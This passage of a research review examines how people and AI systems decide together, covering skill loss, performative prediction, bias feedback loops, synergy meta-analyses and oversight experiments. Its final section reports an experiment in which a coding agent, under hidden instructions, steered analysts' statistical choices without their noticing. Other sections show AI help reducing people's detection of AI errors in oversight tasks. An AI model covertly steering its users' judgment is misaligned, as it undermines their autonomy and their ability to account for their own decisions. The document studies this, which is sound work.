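Every difference is statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second trial. The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second trial, they screened people on problems solved alone, and the gap was 6 points rather than 17.

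Part of the remaining gap may be due to missed practice, since the people without AI had worked through the earlier problems themselves. But in the second trial, the participants who said they mainly asked the AI for answers scored 11 points lower than on their pretest, while the group without AI barely changed. This suggests that missed practice wasn't the only cause, although these participants chose how to use the AI and may have been less motivated from the start.

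Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might fade within hours. Participants' pay did not depend on right answers, so they lost no money by skipping questions. Evidence of lost skill among practising doctors comes from observational studies. Even so, the trials matter for any plan that relies on a person to take over when the machine fails, because a test of the person alone, done before they started using the machine, may overstate how well they would do.

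People may also behave differently once they know they are dealing with a machine. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but this difference disappeared when the researchers told them the partner was a bot. A rule requiring disclosure could therefore change how a combined system behaves even if its software stays the same.

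### Decisions alter the data

Suppose a bank predicts a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people make decisions using that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

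PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Standard machine learning assumes a fixed distribution, but here changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. The usual response is to retrain the model as new data arrives:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Each new model is the best fit to data that the previous model influenced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it influences produces the same model.

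This numerical example about the bank adapts Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin. Half the applicants have a weak credit history, and 70% of them would default if the bank forecast 50% for everyone and charged everyone the same rate. Each point by which the forecast for this group exceeds 50% raises its actual default rate by a quarter of a point, because of the higher interest. Of the other half, who have strong histories, 30% would default at a forecast of 50%, and each point by which their forecast falls below 50% lowers their default rate by a quarter of a point. The numbers are invented and far higher than real default rates.

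| Model | Forecast for weak histories | Share who then default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any training | 50% | 70% |
| First trained model | 70% | 75% |
| After one retraining | 75% | 76.25% |
| After two retrainings | 76.25% | 76.56% |
| Stable point | 76.67% | 76.67% |

Each training round cuts the distance to the stable point to a quarter of its previous value, so the loop settles quickly. The forecasts then match the outcomes, and the model would look excellent in the bank's records. But using the model has raised defaults in this group by almost seven points, and comparing forecasts with outcomes could not reveal that. To explain a default causally, the bank would need to know what would have happened at a different interest rate.

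The stable model also does not have the lowest performative risk. A model that forecast a 90% default rate for applicants with weak histories and 10% for those with strong ones would have a mean squared error of 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. Its error would be lower because its forecasts would raise the default rate among weak applicants to 80%, making their defaults easier to predict. A bank that chose a model only by its prediction error would therefore prefer one that harms more of these borrowers.

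Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, and β limits how fast its slope can change. The ratio γ/β is at most 1, so the data must move less than the model. In the bank example, outcomes move a quarter as much as the forecast.

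If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose a navigation app forecasts whether a road will be jammed. If it forecasts a jam, every driver avoids the road and it stays clear. The retrained model then forecasts a clear road, every driver takes it, and a jam forms. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

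Retraining can also settle on a poor model. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that stable models are close to the best ones when the feedback is weak and the loss is not too sensitive to changes in the data. But in an example from the follow-up paper *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk when the feedback strength is between half the threshold and the threshold.

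The theory also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. It therefore doesn't cover much of the adaptation described above, since loan officers may come to trust a score more each year and borrowers may learn how to improve theirs. Perdomo and colleagues used a real credit dataset in their test but assumed a formula for how borrowers respond. The condition is therefore most useful for showing that a bank needs to measure how strongly people react to a change in the model.

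### People absorb a machine's bias

People can also learn a machine's errors and pass them on. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

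The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias. When they used random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. If the faces carry no information about the labels, always choosing the more common label gives the fewest errors.

A new group of 50 people then judged sets of faces, saw the classifier's answer for each set and could change their own. Before working with the classifier, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to an average of 56.3% while they worked with it, and to 61.4% in the last of six blocks. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, so their own judgement had shifted. The researchers found no such drift when they replaced the classifier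 with other people.

How much people drifted depended on how the answers were labelled as well as on the answers themselves. People who believed that the classifier was another person drifted less, reaching 55.3% in the last block. People who saw human answers labelled as AI also drifted, to 54.6%. A forecast based only on the machine's outputs would miss the label's effect.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers. Their experiment shows a bias passing from people to a machine and then to other people, but not whether the bias would keep growing over further rounds. They also did not establish how long the drift lasts. A separate experiment found a similar shift with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that produced White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures,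 participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%.

### Many people and machines interact

In a larger group, the result also depends on who is connected to whom. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews experiments on groups that search for solutions together. If every member can see everyone else's work, a good solution spreads quickly, which helps with easy problems. On hard problems with many mediocre solutions, such a group tends to settle on one of them too early. A group with fewer connections does better because its members keep trying different things for longer.

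Interaction can also produce a bias that no member has on its own. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language-model agents developed a strong shared bias as they settled on common conventions. The agents were individually unbiased, so testing each one separately would not have revealed the problem.

Conversely, an apparent flaw in one component can help the group. In *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), 4,000 people played a colour coordination game in 230 networks of 20 players. Each player tried to choose a colour that differed from those of their neighbours. The researchers added three bots to some networks and varied the bots' positions and how often they acted at random.

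A line of four players with two colours shows why randomness might help. Suppose they have chosen green, red, red and green, so the two in the middle clash. If either of them switches, they clash with their other neighbour instead. No player can reduce the number of clashes alone, so the group is stuck. If the last player switches to red at random, there are two clashes, but the third player can then remove both by switching to green.

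Shirado and Christakis found that bots with a little randomness, placed in central positions, cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. They helped most on hard problems. Part of the benefit came from changes in how the human players behaved towards each other, so it spread beyond the bots' neighbours. A test of the bots alone might have counted their random moves as errors. However, the result supports only a small amount of randomness, in one kind of game.

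Hemmatian and colleagues extend such findings to mixed groups in general, and mark many of their predictions as conjectures.

| Claim about groups of people and AI agents | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| A few well-placed bots can help people coordinate | Experiments with mixed groups |
| Mixed groups keep their ideas varied for longer than groups of AI agents alone | Experiment with mixed groups |
| Adding AI agents helps at first but harms the group once people are a minority | Separate studies of the two ends; the full curve is still a prediction |
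| An AI agent at the centre speeds up agreement but risks early agreement on a poor answer | Conjecture |
| One person directing many agents becomes a bottleneck for checking their work | Conjecture |
| An AI that passes hard cases to people will pass on the wrong ones if it misjudges its own confidence | Conjecture |
| The group drifts towards the machines' pace unless it has checkpoints at a human pace | Conjecture |

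The conjectures extend to delegation and the handling of exceptions. Hemmatian and colleagues derive them largely from studies of all-human or all-AI groups. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but their own evidence on variety of ideas shows its weakness. The all-AI groups began with more varied ideas, but the mixed groups overtook them over successive rounds. Nobody could have predicted that by averaging the results for people and machines. To test the conjectures, they propose experiments that change one feature at a time, such as replacing a person with an AI agent in the same position.

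### Feedback that makes a system steadier

Machines that react to each other can destabilise a system, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash of 2010, but machines can also stabilise one. Cooperation in human groups usually declines over repeated rounds of a public-goods game, in which members pay to benefit others. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) added bots that used only local information to intervene in people's choice of partners. In an experiment with 1,024 people in 64 networks, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% with this approach.

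Learning from a machine can also improve a person's own judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right before seeing an algorithm's estimate. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 after they worked with an accurate algorithm. In a follow-up with more rounds, it fell by 3.6 points, and the improvement grew with practice. A radiologist who learns from a good classifier in this way would become more accurate and might need it less.

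A biased algorithm shifted people's estimates towards its errors, and its measured influence was comparable to the accurate algorithm's. Yet participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. A hospital therefore can't rely on asking its radiologists whether a classifier is improving or distorting their judgement. It has to repeat the radiologists' component test as they continue to use the classifier.

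## Experiments on how well people and machines decide together

Until a hospital has a new classifier, it has to forecast how its radiologists will perform with it from experiments on other people and other machines. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, averaged 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, which is called augmentation. However, only 171 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, the opposite of synergy.

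The same researchers had found this pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis, which averaged the results of many studies. The table gives the average differences in units called g.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of AI | Mostly traditional, such as classifiers | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

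The two sets of studies barely overlap, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on one kind of machine. The fall from −0.23 in 2024 to −0.35 in 2026 is weak evidence that human-machine pairs have got worse, because the 2026 confidence interval (−0.52 to −0.18) includes the 2024 figure.

### What the averages can forecast

Hedges' g expresses a difference in units of how much scores normally vary:

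g = J × (mean score with AI − mean score in the comparison group) / (standard deviation of scores)

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects a bias in small samples. If scores follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. This scale lets Vaccaro and colleagues combine studies that measured accuracy, speed or quality. But a hospital can't turn g into a number of missed cancers without knowing how much its own radiologists' scores vary.

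Heterogeneity is a bigger obstacle to forecasting. The usual measure is I², the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences and not from chance in sampling:

I² = τ² / (τ² + v)

Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy. At 93.8%, the variance of the true effects (τ²) is about 15 times the typical variance due to sampling (v).

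I² is a ratio, so calculating how widely the true effects vary also requires v. If, for illustration, a typical comparison had 50 people on each side, v would be about 0.04 and τ about 0.78, and 95% of true effects would lie between −1.9 and 1.2. About a third of settings would show synergy, even though the average is clearly negative. Further experiments would estimate the average more precisely but wouldn't shrink this range, so the next hospital's result could still fall anywhere in it.

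Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler (2025), in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, suggest why results vary so much. They reviewed empirical studies from 2018 to 2024 and identified 24 factors that affect how well people and AI perform together. They also mapped how the factors depend on each other, often in non-linear ways, and concluded that joint performance is unlikely to be an easily predicted combination of inputs. Their review is qualitative, so it doesn't show how strong each dependency is. Even if each factor had only two settings, there would be almost 17 million combinations, and experiments have tried very few of them.

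A forecaster can predict more accurately from experiments that resemble the planned system than from the overall average. The most useful feature to match is which party performs better alone. In the 2024 data, pairs tended to show synergy when the person was better than the AI, and a loss when the AI was better. In the 2026 data, people improved more on their own solo performance when the AI was the stronger party. These findings are consistent if pairs usually perform somewhere between their two members, as the invented radiologist and classifier did. Testing each party alone therefore gives a rough idea of which kind of gain to expect.

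Pairs that divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, also did better on both measures. AI explanations were associated with more augmentation, and paid online workers gained less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these as hypotheses to test. They examined one feature at a time, although the features overlap across studies, and they didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

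The synergy figure also comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, the ones that tested the AI alone, and these may differ from the rest. Without the 8 most unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant. Small experiments are also statistically biased against synergy, because chance is more likely to have inflated the better of two measured scores. The augmentation figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains.

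AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full papers. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from the papers it checked. These results are reassuring about the extracted numbers but are weaker evidence about how many eligible studies the agents missed.

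### Learning from feedback

Participants in these experiments usually have little experience with the AI they are using. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the studies gave such feedback.

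| Experimental conditions | Results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows may differ because an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the AI is right. With feedback, people can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better AI over time, but only if the cases contained useful signals about when to follow it.

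The Max Planck Institute for Human Development called the earlier verdict "overly pessimistic" when it announced the reanalysis in October 2026 in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. That may be right, but the evidence for synergy with feedback is still thin. Both positive estimates have intervals that include zero, and the larger estimate is based on 24 results. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues describe the results as correlational. Their reanalysis also covers only the 2024 studies, so it can't explain the loss in the newer ones.

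A forecaster needs to know how soon people will learn that they were wrong. In breast screening, a radiologist who recalls a healthy woman may learn of the false alarm within weeks, but one who clears a woman with cancer may learn of the miss years later, or never. An experiment that reveals the right answer after every scan would therefore probably overestimate how well radiologists and machines decide together in actual screening.

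### Different baselines and different conversations

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It estimates that working with an AI raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B and 24 points with GPT-4o. These are gains over the person alone, so they are augmentation and agree with the positive average in *AutoAnalysis*. Riedl and Weidmann instead call them synergy, by which they mean improvement that comes from the joint process and that neither party's own contribution explains.

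Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which would be synergy in the stricter sense. This does conflict with the result of Kong and colleagues, who found no clear synergy with either AI in the same dataset, ChatBench.

| Accuracy alone | Riedl and Weidmann | Kong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 78.7% |

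The figures for people are fairly close, but Llama's accuracy in one analysis is twice its accuracy in the other. Kong and colleagues used only part of the data, which could explain some of the 40-point gap but hardly all of it. How the AI was questioned probably matters more, because a model that has to answer immediately with a letter will usually do worse at mathematics than one that can work through the problem first. The right baseline for a hospital is the accuracy the AI would have without a radiologist, given the prompts and time the hospital would then use.

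This problem also affects some of Riedl and Weidmann's other evidence. They found that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, and concluded that people weren't simply copying its answers. But if the solo test understated what the AI could do, the AI may have produced some of those gains by finding the answer during a longer conversation.

Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with explanations and could not reply to it. On average, these people did better than either people or the AI alone. Almost all the gain came from following the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The pairs achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement available to someone who always chose the better answer. Comparing the two experiments suggests that being able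 to question an AI helps people catch its errors, but the experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not fully explain the difference.

The older experiment also shows that a result may not carry over even to other questions within the same task. Riedl and Weidmann treated the experiment's questions as a sample from all the questions that might have been asked. The advantage over the better party then held up for judging the sentiment of reviews and similar text, but not for logical reasoning, where a different set of questions might have given a different result.

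Testing people alone also doesn't fully identify who will do best with the AI. In ChatBench, the correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who answered more questions alone, which allowed a more precise estimate of their ability. People whose prompts took account of what the AI did and didn't know tended to do better with it. That might reflect a social skill, as Riedl and Weidmann suggest, or it might just be that well-specified prompts get better responses.

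### Errors that an average hides

A forecast can correctly predict the accuracy of a human-machine pair without showing what the person contributes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports tests on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a chatbot was lying. Researchers from Sampura Research and several universities, with one author from the UK AI Security Institute, collected answers from 416 online workers. They treated the most common answer among three people as the answer of a committee.

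In one condition, the workers saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with a short reason for each. Committee accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

| Questions | Committee right without help | Committee right with help |
| --- | --- | --- |
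| 653 that Sonnet alone got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 that Sonnet alone got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

The workers gave 48 more correct answers on questions Sonnet got right and 56 fewer on questions it got wrong, so the committees caught fewer of Sonnet's mistakes even though overall accuracy was almost the same.

The effect was similar when Google's Gemini model split each question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, while accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong on its own fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. This method is meant to leave the difficult parts to people, but on questions about cultural knowledge Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

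The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but the list of answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. On detailed plans that were in fact unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list and to 84.9% with the divided questions.

The researchers describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. They also identified AI errors from answers the model gave separately, which were not always the answers the workers saw. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web when tested alone but not when helping people. Still, the pattern appeared with both models, and a separate experiment had a similar result. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) reports that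 AI help gave no measurable advantage to teams checking whether social science results could be reproduced, and that those teams detected fewer major errors.

A program could try to recover the lost corrections by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. With Sonnet and unassisted committees, a program that chose the correct answer whenever either source gave it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the program scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

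### An AI that gets worse

A stable average is most dangerous when the machine changes, because people have to notice the change. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

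The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians' final answer matched its wrong answer in about 42% of those cases. They would have made some of these mistakes without the AI. But half the physicians had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and those first answers did not become less accurate as the AI got worse, so the decline came from what they did after seeing the advice.

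Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer is a common proposal for preventing automation bias, but it didn't help here. In the last block, the physicians who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings per block, this is weak evidence that the method does harm, but it doesn't support relying on the method as a safeguard. The physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians mistakenly doubted themselves rather than the AI.

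Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said so. A hospital that relied on physicians to report a failing AI would therefore have received few reports.

The experiment compressed the failure into 40 cases, always in the same order. The physicians had no access to the patient or other clinical information. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. They meant the mismatch as an extra clue that something was wrong, but it may also have confused the physicians. A slower or more irregular decline might be easier or harder to notice.

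The size of the effect varies a great deal between experiments, even among doctors. In the mammogram study described earlier, the AI's first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, but only from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The radiologists chose a category on a longer scale than normal or abnormal, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those for heart sounds.

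### Too little reliance and too much

Doctors can also rely too little on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. They moved towards the AI's predictions, but by less than they should have. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

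The average again combined benefits and harms. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but hurt the performance of those who were confident. In contrast, giving radiologists the patient's clinical history improved their accuracy, so they could use information that the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving an AI's evidence too little weight can't by itself make a person less accurate than they would be without the AI. The harm must have another cause, and the model that best fits their data includes double counting, as the overlap model does, though ChatBench could not confirm this effect. This explains how the same radiologist can rely on an AI too little and still make mistakes by following it.

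The researchers then calculated who should decide each case. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely the radiologist with the AI's prediction. Giving each case to only one of them would also make the decisions easier to forecast, because separate tests of the radiologist and the AI would apply directly. The forecast would still depend on assigning the right cases to each, and on radiologists keeping their skill when they see only some of the cases.

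Reliance can also depend on the direction of the machine's mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh for some teachers, who saw work that deserved 8, and too lenient for others, who saw work that deserved 2.

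When teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, their own marks were on average 1.38 points away from the fair mark if they believed the harsh one came from a colleague, and 1.58 points away if they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics and location, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, teachers' beliefs about its source made no detectable difference. A forecast based on how teachers handle an AI's lenient marks would therefore miss the larger errors they make when its marks are too harsh.

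The label accounts for only a small part of the result, however. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have produced a gap of 3 points, so teachers corrected about half of the error under either label, even with a checklist in front of them. Ordinary marking has no such checklist, and the label's effect there could be larger or smaller.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations. The finding about harsh marks is much more secure because it comes from random assignment.

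### Whether people are easier to predict than machines

These experiments measure how well people perform with a machine. They don't directly test the common-sense argument that a person is easier for other people to predict than a machine is. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 119 students and a computer game in which the player lands a spaceship on the moon. After playing 30 rounds, the students watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings by a person and by an AI, guessed whether each would succeed, and earned money for correct guesses.

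| Recorded landing | Correct guesses, AI | Correct guesses, person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed | 54.2% | 65.9% |

These figures are for students who knew whether a person or an AI was flying. Students who didn't know also predicted the person better than the AI, so the difference came from the style of flying, not the label. People usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then descended, while the AI often came down outside the pad and slid across the ground towards it. The researchers had matched the AI and the human player for success, so a difference in skill doesn't explain why the AI was harder to predict.

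This supports the view that people can anticipate others who approach a task as they would. But the evidence comes from one game, one AI, and observers with no inside knowledge. An engineer with a copy of the AI could have run it from the same starting position and predicted its landings far better than the students did.

Kandul and colleagues also tested the person and the AI separately. In a combined system, an observer has to predict how a person will respond to a machine, and the person may have to predict the machine, especially its failures, to know when to step in. The students predicted the AI's failures only slightly better than chance. They also didn't realise that they were worse at predicting the AI than the person. They estimated that they had guessed right about equally often for both, so they would have had no reason to watch the AI more closely.

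## Experiments on whether people can say why the decision was made

A hospital that can't predict what a radiologist and a classifier will decide together can still ask the radiologist afterwards to explain the decision. In ordinary work, nobody can check that explanation because nobody knows what actually caused the decision. Experimenters can get around this by randomizing the machine's recommendations. If people's choices then follow the recommendations, the recommendations must have caused many of those choices, and the experimenters can see whether anyone mentions the machine's influence.

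### A coin flip and fifty analysts

Anthropic tested the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, in a randomised trial published in October 2026 (*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*). Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action causes, analysed a dataset with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*).

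The data concerned a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service for its members. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise end it. But the board had not said how to measure productivity, so each analyst had to make four choices, each between two defensible options, and then recommend a policy.

For each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions required the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to concede if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives the results for each decision in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

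| Decision | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes since enrolment, or differences in level after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

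On average the analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, against the 50% expected if it had no influence. Some of those choices would have been the same anyway. To separate them out, Herdagdelen and colleagues calculated a flip rate:

flip rate = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing option A when the agent favours B

With 86% following the agent in both cases, this is 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice either way, and the coin matched that choice in about 14. So the agent's leaning had no effect on roughly one in six of the choices that matched it, and an individual analyst's report doesn't show which ones.

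The flip rate was the first of four results the researchers had preregistered. The p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least as large as the one found if the agent's leaning had no effect.

| Effect of the agent's leaning on | Size | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four analytical decisions | 72 points | Below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
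| Abandoning a position already taken | 53 points | Below 0.001 |

The two middle results are not statistically significant, but they do not rule out an effect of the leaning there. With about 25 analysts on each side, a difference of 17 points has a standard error of about 14, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

The last result is based on 38 cases in which an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent argued against two of the plan's choices, the analyst told it to go ahead with its own recommendation.

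KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report in the German trade press, notes that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants, a third of the total, had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data. Most reasonable changes to the analysis would not remove an effect of 72 points, so the delay matters little for the main finding. It would have mattered more if the researchers had claimed success for the two borderline results.

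### What the analysts said afterwards

After the work, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other. They could not look back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When rating the final recommendation, 52% considered it more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100) as those who had departed from it at least once (73).

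An analyst who repeats a good argument that persuaded them is not making up a reason. People who learn a method from a textbook usually defend it on its merits without mentioning the book. The questionnaire also asked for reasons, and "the agent suggested it" is a poor reason for a statistical choice. Herdagdelen and colleagues accept that the analysts may have been persuaded or may simply have gone along with the agent. The 52% figure is also less damning than it looks, because it concerns the final recommendation, on which the agent's direct influence was not statistically significant.

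Even so, the analysts' answers do not explain what caused their choices. Suppose an analyst writes that yield per hectare is the measure farmers understand best. That may be true, and the analyst may believe it. But if the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would probably have chosen yield per unit of cost and given an equally sensible reason. A board that read only the written reasons would not know that the choice depended on anything besides the merits. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

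In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service. Guessing the more common recommendation every time would have been right 61% of the time. The leanings influenced the recommendations by changing the estimated gain. Each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%, so the analysts' earlier choices left them little to decide when they came to the recommendation.

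This combined system was therefore fairly predictable, although its human members gave misleading accounts of it. The prediction required no information about the analysts, only the agent's position, which the researchers knew because they had assigned it. In ordinary use nobody assigns the agent a position, but it may still have one. KIberblick reports that without instructions to favour anything, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A manager could discover such a preference with a component test, running the agent alone several times, and might then forecast what analysts working with it will choose. The trial doesn't show how accurate that forecast would be, because an agent without instructions to argue for an option may press its view less.

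The 91% figure also matters to anyone comparing reports. If ten teams use the same agent and reach the same conclusion, a reader may count ten independent analyses even though much of the agreement comes from the agent.

The agent's users also did better work. Reviewers who didn't know which analyses had used AI found serious flaws of method or coding in 3 of the 50 done with the agent and 6 of the 11 done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The difference in flaws is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 11 people had chosen to work without the agent, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did a data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The two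 findings are compatible because the first compares users with non-users and the second compares users with one another. Banning the agent to get more honest accounts could well produce worse analyses.

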